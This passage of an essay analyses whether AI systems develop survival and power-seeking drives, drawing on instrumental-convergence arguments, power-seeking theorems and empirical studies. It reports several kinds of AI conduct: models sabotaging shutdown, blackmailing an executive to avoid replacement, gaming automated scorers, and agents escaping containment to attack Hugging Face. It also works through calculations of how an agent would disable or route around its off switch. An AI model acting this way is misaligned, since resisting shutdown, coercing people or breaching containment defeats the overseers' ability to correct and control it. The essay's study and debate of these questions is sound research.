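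Khan and colleagues conclude that the preferences are largely a product of how researchers ask. But developers may have trained GPT-4o to say that all lives are equal, and the neutral option may have let it give the approved answer. An employer who sincerely says he doesn't care how tall his staff are may still keep hiring tall people. The exchange rate is also hard to dismiss as a way of breaking ties, because Mazeika and colleagues calculated it from outcomes with different numbers of lives.

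When Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors and changed the phrasing, the rankings given by GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed strongly correlated. This is evidence against the criticism, sometimes made, that such choices change whenever someone rewords the question. Khan and colleagues found a different kind of instability. In opinion surveys, reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's responses by more than the standard deviation between the people of different countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A ranking may therefore be steady within one format but a poor guide to the model's answers in another, and an even poorer guide to its actions.

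### A prize the model should want

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences motivate anything. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant proposal summaries and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. Each piece was a competition entry, and the model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of AI judges compared the two entries without knowing about the promised funding.

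Excluding ties, the entry with the preferred prize won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. But the models had room to improve, since adding an appeal to work hard raised the win rate to 76.8 per cent, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" raised it to 61.2 per cent.

Imitation explains this pattern fairly well. A world-class essayist usually writes better than a merely skilled one, so a model that continues text plausibly should write better after the compliment. A system that wanted the prize and reasoned about how to get it should have tried harder to get the outcome it preferred, but these models didn't.

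However, the prizes may have been too similar. Three of the four groups of outcomes consisted of lives saved, and differed only in the nationality, religion or species of those saved. A decent person who slightly prefers one charity would probably write just as good an essay for the other. The models did worse when Zhou and Ackerman offered to fund something harmful. Even after the researchers removed refusals, those entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written without any mention of a cause. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so developers probably instilled the one aversion that clearly affected the work on purpose.

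Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match both the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. A preference may therefore affect what a model recommends without making it work harder.

### Two agents with nothing to eat

Masumori and Ikegami studied behaviour instead of stated preferences. They let language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and gained 50 by stepping on an energy source. It could also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The researchers gave the agents no goal. When energy was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced until the population was growing exponentially. In another run, an agent wrote itself notes about maintaining "colony viability".

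In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3 per cent of trials. The researchers then told the agent, in one added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

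These percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. Even if the extra sentence had no effect, six attacks across twelve trials would split at least that unevenly about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the fall as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression came from a real survival instinct and wasn't just a way of playing a game. Imitation seems at least as good an explanation. The extra sentence changed nothing about the energy or the rules, so an agent working out how to last longest should have attacked as often as before. But it did change the kind of story the agent was in. The original prompt included the warning "you die", the option to "attack and kill", and a request for the agent's thoughts and feelings. A survival story might begin that way, and starving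 people in such stories do terrible things. Still, an agent that cared about surviving might also attack less after learning that it was only in a game.

One could separate these explanations by keeping the rules and changing the words. Instead of energy and death, the prompt could describe a counter and say that an agent takes no more turns once its counter falls below zero. An agent that was calculating how to stay in the simulation would behave as before, while one that was following the story would no longer have the words that prompted its behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder words for killing and saw similar behaviour, but their prompt still warned about dying.

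They also told agents to fetch a treasure within 20 steps. With a safe path, GPT-4o always complied. When the only path led through poison and the prompt warned that the agent would die soon after stepping in it, compliance fell to 33.3 per cent. Reasoning about how to complete the task could explain this result, since a dead agent can't collect treasure. Researchers could test this by telling the agent that it would live just long enough to pick up the treasure. An agent that cared only about the task would then go, so if it still refused, copied human caution would be a more likely explanation.

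GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, which is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct common to all models. Masumori and Ikegami say that every model showed some survival-oriented behaviour, but they count attacking, sharing and reproducing as such behaviour, so almost any sensible action seems to qualify.

Some agents in the Kempner Institute's grid worlds also came to attack each other, and as in GPT-4o's case, the agent attacked lost its energy. They had never seen human writing and developed this behaviour through generations of selection, whereas GPT-4o attacked its neighbour without having gone through such selection.

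### Whose preferences are they?

A short instruction can replace one set of preferences with another. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician, then asked it for the same kind of choices. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. Fitted utilities can therefore describe a character that the model is playing, which is presumably the assistant when nobody names another.

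Smaller changes of role matter too. Khan and colleagues had models act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach and compare pairs of job application letters that expressed different cultural values. The role clearly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, such as whether a letter stressed the individual or the group.

The first stage of training may leave a model able to play many characters, and later training may make some of them more likely. This would help explain two results from the last section, the small models that took on new characters and the change in GPT-4o after training on insecure code. On this view, a model inherits the ability to play characters with human motives more than it inherits the motives themselves.

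Even if a motive belongs to the assistant character and not to the model itself, it has the same effects when the model plays the assistant in nearly every conversation and has tools to act with. Older writing contains few real AI assistants, so to infer what such a character wants, a model can draw on human beings, fictional machines and whatever its developers have written.

The most direct way to measure how much fictional machines influence a model's motives is to change its training text. Researchers can train two models the same way, except that one model's text leaves out stories and essays about rebellious machines, and then compare how the two behave in the same situations. A motive that comes from those texts should be weaker in the model trained without them. If a model resists deletion because of its own reasoning that it can't finish a task once deleted, it should still resist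 without those texts. The test works less well for the fear of death in general, because that fear appears in everything from hospital leaflets to love songs, and nobody could remove it all.

Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective gives some reason to think that descriptions in training text can affect a model's behaviour. Its model learned of 52 faults in automated scorers from invented documents, and it later exploited some that the researchers had never rewarded it for exploiting. But they had rewarded it for exploiting others, so the documents didn't produce the behaviour by themselves.

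### Mammalian drives on purpose

Before today's language models existed, some researchers proposed deliberately giving AI some of the values humans inherited from evolution. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) divide human values into three parts: those shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. They suggest that an AI learning human values should start from the mammalian part, because with a better first guess it would need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. In one thought experiment, an AI that starts with mammalian values studies all of human literature, cinema and the internet, and gradually acquires the subtler values of human society.

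Language models learn from human writing without first having a mammal's emotions, so whatever attachment or fear they have comes from descriptions of it.

Sarma and Hay's proposal also doesn't settle which drives an AI should have. Their list of deep-rooted mammalian emotions includes love and playfulness, but also anger and territoriality. If the list is only a first guess about what people care about, including territoriality does no harm, since an AI can know that people are territorial without being territorial itself. But Sarma and Hay also describe the mammalian drives as the AI's own starting goals, and a machine built that way might be territorial. They also cite, with apparent approval, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should have no innate desire to protect itself, though nearly all mammals have that desire.

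## Would a mind that did not evolve still seek survival and power?

A designer who followed Russell's principle would leave the desire for self-protection out of a machine. Some scientists think this takes no effort, because nothing would put the desire there. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by Zador and LeCun, argues that animals became intelligent because intelligence helped them survive and reproduce, and that natural selection built those aims into their nervous systems. Zador and LeCun wrote that AI systems didn't go through natural selection and so never needed a survival instinct. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, so in a machine it can serve whatever goals people set.

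Zador and LeCun also compare intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. This is reasonable evidence about dominance but not about the drive to survive, since elephants and orangutans of both sexes try to stay alive.

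Pinker made much the same argument that year in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. Human reasoning comes "bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources" because natural selection is competitive, and he thinks it a mistake to treat this feature of the human brain as part of intelligence itself. He also found it reassuring that a machine that wanted power would need people to build its processors and connect it to the world, and that engineers test a technology before they rely on it. He added that rates of death in accidents at home, at work and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since the early twentieth century.

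These arguments depend on separating intelligence from goals, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does. Either side of the debate could agree with Pinker that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If intelligence doesn't produce ambition, it doesn't produce concern for people either. The two sides disagree about what a machine will do once somebody has given it a goal.

### The robot that fetches coffee

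In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro considered a robot built only to play chess. He thought that unless its designers took special precautions, it would resist being switched off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources, because these would help it play chess. Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their current final goals, becoming more intelligent and gaining resources. He called this *instrumental convergence*. Neither argument assumes that the agent evolved. Staying in existence, for example, is useful because a goal about the future is usually easier to reach if an agent with that goal is still there to pursue it.

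In a public Facebook exchange with LeCun, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot that gets a reward only for bringing coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot can press a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for getting the coffee then includes pressing the button, although nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or fear of death.

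A milder version, in which the robot disables its own off switch, shows how the calculation works. Suppose success is worth 1, the chance that someone switches the robot off first is 0.1, and disabling the switch takes time and effort worth 0.01. The expected value is 0.9 if the robot leaves the switch alone and 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch.

LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. He compared it to building a car without brakes. The safeguards he means are extra terms in the objective, such as a penalty of 0.2 for disabling the switch. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79, so the robot leaves it alone.

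The penalty works for the act it covers. But suppose the robot could also lock the kitchen door to keep the person from reaching the switch, and that doing so would lower its score by 0.02.

| Plan | Chance of coffee | Cost and penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Disable the switch, no penalty | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Disable the switch, with the penalty | 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
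| Lock the door | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The robot now locks the door. Its designers could add a penalty for that too, but they would have to think of it first. They would also have to get the amounts right. In general, the robot disables the switch when

p > c + k

where p is the chance that someone will switch it off, c is the cost of disabling the switch and k is the penalty. A penalty of 0.2 is enough while p is 0.1. If the robot learns that its owner is in a bad mood and p rises to 0.3, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7 and disabling it is still worth 0.79.

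By the same formula, Russell overstated his case when he said that the robot would press its button however small the chance of being switched off. That is true only if the cost of pressing is zero. With a cost of 0.01 and no penalty, a robot with a 0.005 chance of being switched off does better not to press the button.

### Can designers foresee every such act?

Zador's main reply was that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. If disabling the switch carried a 15 per cent chance that people would notice and stop the robot, the plan would be worth 0.85 − 0.01 = 0.84, and the robot would leave the switch alone. But it would do so only because people could stop it. A robot that was stronger, or better at hiding what it had done, would face a smaller risk and might disable the switch. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field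 and leave people unharmed. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

LeCun also made a point that limits Russell's argument: once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to protect itself, and anyone can turn it off. An animal, by contrast, still fears death after it finishes a meal. LeCun's point applies less to tasks with no natural end, such as keeping a shop's website running. Someone who wants machines without a survival drive therefore has a reason to give them short, limited tasks.

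He also thinks instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. But orangutans live mostly alone, and dominating a neighbour might not gain them much. The strength of an instrumental goal depends on how much it helps. In the coffee example, being able to ignore the switch is worth 0.1 to the robot, and it would be worth nothing if a second robot could fetch the coffee instead.

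LeCun accepts that designers will make mistakes, and says they must therefore be able to change a machine's objective when bad effects appear. He gave the example of Facebook, where he worked, which he said stopped maximising clicks once the harm became clear. Russell used the same example against him, arguing that Facebook had connected a very powerful system to billions of people with the wrong objective, which LeCun had said only stupid designers would do.

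Facebook's engineers could correct their system because it could not plan around them. The coffee robot can plan, and if it expects its owner to change its objective to making tea, its current objective gives it as much reason to prevent that change as to prevent being switched off. This is why Bostrom lists keeping one's final goals among the convergent instrumental goals. LeCun's method of correction therefore has to be in place, and protected by the objective itself, before the machine can get around it.

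As a last resort, LeCun proposed building a second machine only to stop the first. He expects it to win if the two have similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. That is often true in games, where both sides know the rules. But a guard machine would also have to recognise misconduct, and its designers would have to give it a good objective. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, inferred that Russell was worried about machines that had weapons and might be misaligned too.

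Bengio thought that much of the disagreement might be about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, and that Russell would not. He seems right about their attitudes to risk, but they also disagreed about the facts. LeCun thinks designing objectives is an old problem that societies already handle through laws and education, and that it is easier with machines because engineers can change them directly. Russell doubts that anyone can write down a complete objective in advance.

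Russell proposes leaving the machine unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues, explains why this could help. Suppose a robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants coffee, which would be worth 1, and a 40 per cent chance that coffee would keep her awake, which would be worth −1. If it disables its off switch and makes coffee, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it leaves the switch alone, and she uses it exactly when she doesn't want coffee, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the robot benefits from her ability to switch it off.

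The result depends on how much the robot trusts its owner's judgement. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.6 − e. This falls below 0.2 when e exceeds 0.4, so a robot that thinks she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time has a reason to disable the switch. So does one that has become certain she wants coffee, if it thinks she might press the switch by mistake. The method also requires designers to give a trained system the right kind of uncertainty, and they have trouble giving trained systems any property they intend.

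### A theorem about most goals

The coffee robot example uses a single goal, chosen to make a point. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a result about large numbers of goals. They used *Markov decision processes*, mathematical models with a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with certain probabilities, and a reward function that assigns a reward to each state. They defined power, roughly, as the ability to do well under many different reward functions.

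Suppose a machine will end up in one of four states, one of which is off. If it avoids being switched off, it can choose among the other three. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the four states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Of the 24 ways to assign these rewards, six give the off state the highest reward. In the other 18, the best plan is to stay on.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. They take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. If one action keeps open every option that another does, and more, at least as many versions favour the first as favour the second. Staying on usually keeps more options open than being off. The result doesn't depend on how the machine came to exist.

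The result depends on several assumptions. The machine must follow the best possible plan and know exactly what state it is in. The environment must have the right symmetry, so that the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other. The results most relevant to shutdown also assume a patient machine, which gives distant rewards nearly the same weight as immediate ones. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption about planning, showing that similar results hold for imperfect decision-makers if changing their parameters can point them at many different targets.

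No version of the theorem gives the probability that training will produce a particular reward function. The theorem counts shuffled rewards, and a similar count of the rules that fit some training data would wrongly imply that networks can't learn to add. Developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards, and a trained network may not follow a reward function at all. Turner has since warned against using the 2021 theorem to predict what training will produce.

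In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a machine with random desires would tend to choose. He found that it would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more options later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these three tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

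The support is weak because a machine can prefer to stay on without preferring conquest. The four-state machine prefers to stay on in 18 of 24 cases, but each of the three states it can then choose is best in only six. If only one of those three involves taking resources from people, the machine chooses it in six cases, the same number in which it chooses to be off.

The odds change if taking resources leads to further options instead of being an end state. Suppose it leads to ten end states, while the machine's other choices are still the off state and two ordinary ones. If all orderings of the 13 end states' rewards are equally likely, then 10 times out of 13 the best one can be reached only by taking resources. The odds therefore depend largely on whether taking resources would give a machine more options than trading with people or leaving them alone, which varies with the machine's abilities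 and surroundings. A weak machine that attacked people would probably end up with fewer options.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. We often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what the agent wants. A library card gives a scholar more power than a fishing boat does, but a fisherman gains more from the boat. The claim that agents will pursue power by default is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since such power would help with almost any goal.

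### Models that face shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down. Each model worked through a series of simple mathematics problems and learned partway through that the computer would shut down if it asked for the next one. In 100 runs each without an instruction to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged it 79 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 times and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3 times. When the researchers added that instruction, o3 still sabotaged the shutdown 7 times, while the Gemini and Claude models complied.

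Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade extended the tests in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes interfered with shutdown, even when explicitly instructed not to, and in some conditions the rate reached 97 per cent. The prompt's wording made a large difference, and resistance was more common when it included a statement that the model would never run again. Oddly, models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

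In 2026 Palisade ran a similar test with a robot dog controlled by Grok 4. The dog's task was to patrol a room, where it could see a person press a button marked as its shutdown control. The model interfered with the shutdown in three of ten trials with the real robot and in about half of the simulated trials.

One explanation is that the instructions were ambiguous. A person asked to finish a set of problems, and also to allow a shutdown that would leave the set unfinished, may not know which request matters more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the models no longer resisted. Resistance driven by a determined wish to survive should have continued despite that instruction. Ambiguity probably explains much of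 the original result, though it fits less well with the cases in which models interfered despite clear instructions.

Another explanation is that the models had the goal of finishing the task, or had learned in training to get past obstacles to finishing it. This is a good reason to doubt that they have an animal's fear of death, but it is less reassuring than people sometimes suggest. A system that blocks its own shutdown to finish some mathematics problems is doing what Russell said the coffee robot would do. A system that acts from trained habit, without reasoning, also fails to switch off, though the habit may be easier to remove.

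The third candidate is imitation, and the warning about never running again helps to distinguish it from the second. The warning shouldn't affect a model whose only goal is to finish the problems, because the model doesn't finish them whether the shutdown is permanent or lasts an hour. It might well affect a model that is continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a character learns that it is about to die.

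In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put models in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. When the replacement would also have a different goal from the one the model had been given, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so these rates don't indicate how often models would make such threats in an ordinary office.

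In another version, the replacement would have the same aim as the model it replaced. By the coffee argument, the model then has no reason to resist, just as a robot has no reason to protect itself when another robot will bring the coffee. Blackmail became less common, which suggests that the models' given aim affected what they did, but it didn't stop. The remaining blackmail needs another explanation, such as imitation or doubt that the replacement would be as reliable as promised.

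Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only giving the researchers the drama they seemed to want, although a model may also play a role more fully when it takes the story more seriously.

Bengio accepts both the instrumental and the imitation explanations. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he describes staying in operation and gaining control as steps toward almost any other goal, and adds that both are common themes in the text models learn from. In a World Economic Forum interview, he said that evolution made people want to survive, and that it was surprising to see signs of the same thing in AI. He uses words such as "seek" as shorthand for how a system behaves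 and makes no claim about what it feels.

He also proposes predicting how more capable agents will behave by asking what a rational agent would do to reach its goals, since larger models with longer training are better at finding ways to reach theirs. This makes the coffee argument more relevant as models improve. The prediction may fail where training has produced habits that don't serve a goal, which Belrose and Pope think is the usual result. The reason a machine resists shutdown matters a great deal to whoever has to fix it, though hardly at all to someone who just wants to switch it off. If its instructions were ambiguous, clearer ones would solve the problem, and if it is imitating its training text, different text might. If it resists because it has worked out that shutdown would prevent success, its developers have to change what it is trying to achieve.

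### Agents that did what people asked

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored. If METR is right, the attack can be explained without an instinct for dominance, because access to another company's computers looked useful for the agents' task.

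LeCun says the agents in such incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their containment was leaky and badly designed (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He calls the incidents entirely preventable and blames poor oversight.

LeCun may be right about all of that, but it still weakens the position he took in 2019. Russell's robot also does exactly what someone asked it to do. LeCun argued then that anyone clever enough to build a powerful machine would not be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. By his own account, one of the world's leading AI companies has now built powerful agents and contained them badly. Pinker's confidence that engineers test a system before relying on it is also of limited reassurance, because the attack came out of a test. Pinker also wrote in 2019 that no AI program had made a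 move towards taking over the lab. The agents didn't try to enslave anyone, but they broke into the systems of a company unrelated to their task.

Pinker, Zador and LeCun were right that intelligence alone doesn't give machines a drive for dominance, but the incident suggests that a machine without that drive can still do some of the same damage.

### Should AI have goals at all?

By 2026 LeCun and Bengio agreed that language models are unsafe, but they proposed opposite remedies. According to LeCun, Bengio argued at a summit in Delhi in February that AI systems should be modelled on an idealised human scientist and make predictions without having any goal, because goals would give them drives that could bias them dangerously. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply that no system can do anything useful without an objective.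 In his view language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and only imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants systems that can only pursue the goals people give them, within safety limits they can't break.

LeCun still denies that such machines would want power. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports his view that people desire domination because they are social animals who crave prestige, and that machines will desire it only if someone builds the desire in. This repeats his 2019 argument, which answers a worry about emotions but not the case of the coffee robot, which disables its off switch without any desire for domination.

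LeCun's design is closer to the coffee robot than a language model is. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss a machine that uses a model of the world to search for actions that would bring about a state its user specifies. In 2019 LeCun could reply to Russell that almost no AI system was autonomous, since each carried out what it had learned in training without regard to its objective. The machine he wants to build would use its objective every time it planned.

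His safety limits would then have to cover the locked door as well as the switch. A fixed limit could be better than a penalty, because no amount of coffee would outweigh it, but someone still has to define what it forbids. LeCun said in 2019 that part of the objective should be trainable, so that people could teach a machine how to behave without listing every rule. But a trained limit can generalise wrongly, as the CoinRun agent's goal did, and a planner that searches widely is likely to find the cases where it fails.

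Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without acting to bring anything about. It avoids the coffee argument because it would have no preference for getting the coffee. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at a machine learning conference, Bengio based the case for it partly on reports that deception and self-preservation become more frequent as AI systems get better at reasoning and planning.

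LeCun is right that such a system would have an objective in training, since its developers would score it for accuracy. But a forecaster scored only on accuracy does equally well whether or not there is coffee, as long as it predicts correctly. It has no reason to interfere unless its forecasts can change the outcomes used to score it. If it announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true, and training on such results could reward self-fulfilling forecasts. Such training would come close to meeting Butlin's condition for having goals, that a system's learning is sensitive to the effects of its outputs. Developers could reduce the problem by scoring forecasts only against events that the forecasts couldn't have influenced.

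A system that only predicts can still help somebody act. If its owner asks which of ten plans is most likely to get her coffee, the top answer may be a plan that disables the off switch, which she can reject. But if a program automatically carries out the top answer, the system and the program together act as a coffee robot. Bengio's proposal therefore works only while people, or some other check, review the predictions before they are acted on. Companies have a strong commercial reason to remove that step, because customers buy agents largely to avoid approving every action.

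## Could natural selection come to shape the goals of AI systems?

If customers prefer agents that need less supervision, the companies that sell them will grow and other companies will copy their designs. Some writers think this kind of competition is a form of natural selection. If so, Zador and LeCun's point that machines have no evolutionary past does not rule out evolved drives, because machines may acquire them in the future.

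The idea that selection could act on machines is almost as old as Darwin's theory. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, the English writer Samuel Butler got hold of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he moved to New Zealand. In June 1863 The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. The letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection among plants and animals. Butler described the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and thought it might one day drive clocks to extinction.

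Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. His machines have no ambition, jealousy or greed. They become dominant because people find it worthwhile to improve, feed and repair them, until people can't do without them. He thought the machines would treat people kindly, since they would need human help to reproduce. But he was inconsistent about this, writing that the machines' reproduction would always remain in human hands and, a few lines later, that they might eventually develop reproductive organs. Much of the modern debate is about whether machines' reproduction will stay under human control.

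### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), director of the Center for AI Safety, gives the most detailed modern version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. AI systems differ in their design and abilities. New ones resemble old ones, because developers reuse code, data and methods. And people copy and imitate some systems more than others.

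Web browsers have evolved in this sense, though they have no goals. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer a large advantage by making it hard to remove, and some websites worked only with it. But it was slow and insecure, so people moved to rivals such as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design then spread even to Microsoft, whose replacement browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology.

Hendrycks is more worried about agents, because they can act. If one company's marketing agent is instructed never to break the law and another's is instructed not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will probably make more money, and other companies will want one like it. Similarly, if a company has one agent that is easy to switch off and another so entangled in its daily work that switching it off would stop the business for a week, the company will cancel the first when it needs to save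 money.

Unlike the coffee robot, neither agent has to plan its own survival, so Hendrycks's argument also applies to systems that can't reason. He doubts that a paperclip maker would do well in a world with many AI systems, since competitors without such an obsession would beat it.

Natural selection also produced kindness, but Hendrycks doesn't expect it to make AI systems kind towards people. By Hamilton's rule, helping a relative can spread because relatives share genes. An AI system and a human share none, so the rule never favours helping the human. Two copies of the same model are more alike than any siblings, so the rule would favour AI systems that helped each other. People also help those who are likely to help them in return, but a system that was better than people at everything might gain little from their help.

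He expects all this to happen quickly, because the pace of evolution depends on how fast generations pass. He thinks millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime once AI systems design their own successors. He also sees a trend toward systems that are harder to understand. The chess program Deep Blue followed rules that its makers could read. AlphaZero and language models are far more versatile, but nobody fully understands how they reach their answers. Developers accepted this because the newer systems performed better.

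Hendrycks, however, uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people to develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. By this standard, a payroll program that puts clerks out of work is also selfish. A system can be selfish in this sense without wanting power or resisting being switched off. Hendrycks makes a similar point in an appendix, where he notes that elephants without predators evolve to be smaller and weaker, and that a worker bee may die to protect its hive.

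Selection among AI systems wouldn't necessarily give them the goal of being copied. Natural selection gave humans hunger and affection, but few humans care about their reproductive fitness. AI systems would similarly end up with whatever dispositions had led people, or other systems, to copy them.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They reply that the conditions are a bare minimum, which dog breeding also meets, and that knowing they are met barely helps us predict what sort of creature will result.

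They use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a *Darwinian space* whose dimensions measure how closely each population resembles a typical case of natural selection. Three dimensions are how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly fitness changes when a trait changes slightly, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Wolves are typical on all three. Empires are a marginal case because a successful empire grows but doesn't produce small empires that inherit its features. Most computer viruses are also marginal because, although they copy themselves and some spread further than others, they don't mutate.

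AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways. In animals, new variation begins with errors in copying DNA, usually no more than about one for every ten billion letters copied. A computer can copy a model's parameters exactly, so most differences between models exist because an engineer was trying to improve something. Engineers can partly predict what a change will do, and can redesign large parts of a system at once. They also borrow freely from competitors, so a language model may combine methods from a dozen companies and universities, whereas a wolf inherits only from its two parents.

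For Boudry and Friederich, though, the most important dimension is whether anyone with foresight does the selecting.

| Population | Where do differences come from? | What decides which ones get copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | Mutation and sexual reproduction | Survival and mating in the wild |
| Dogs | Mutation and sexual reproduction | Breeders |
| Today's language models | Mostly planned changes | Developers, customers and regulators |
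| AI systems that copy themselves unsupervised | Copying errors, or changes the systems make | Finding computers to run on and avoiding removal |

They accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses the minimal definition to show that AI systems undergo natural selection, but his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from animals such as lions, whose breeding nobody controlled. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mothers will mate again sooner. Dogs also evolved under Lewontin's conditions, but owners usually kill a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it, and many breeds are gentle as a result.

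Dogs also show that the argument about Hamilton's rule leaves out selective breeding. A dog isn't related to its owner in any relevant sense, yet friendliness to humans spread among dogs because humans decided which dogs had puppies. Helpfulness to people can spread among AI systems in the same way, as long as people control how the systems are copied. Boudry points out in a later essay on the paper that companies hurry to change a chatbot that encourages suicide or tells a journalist to leave his wife.

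Hendrycks anticipated some of this, and argues that developers have much less choice than a dog breeder seems to have. If one company rejects an effective agent because it is too pushy, another company will sell a similar one and take its customers. People then mainly select what keeps them competitive, and he sees little point in calling that artificial selection.

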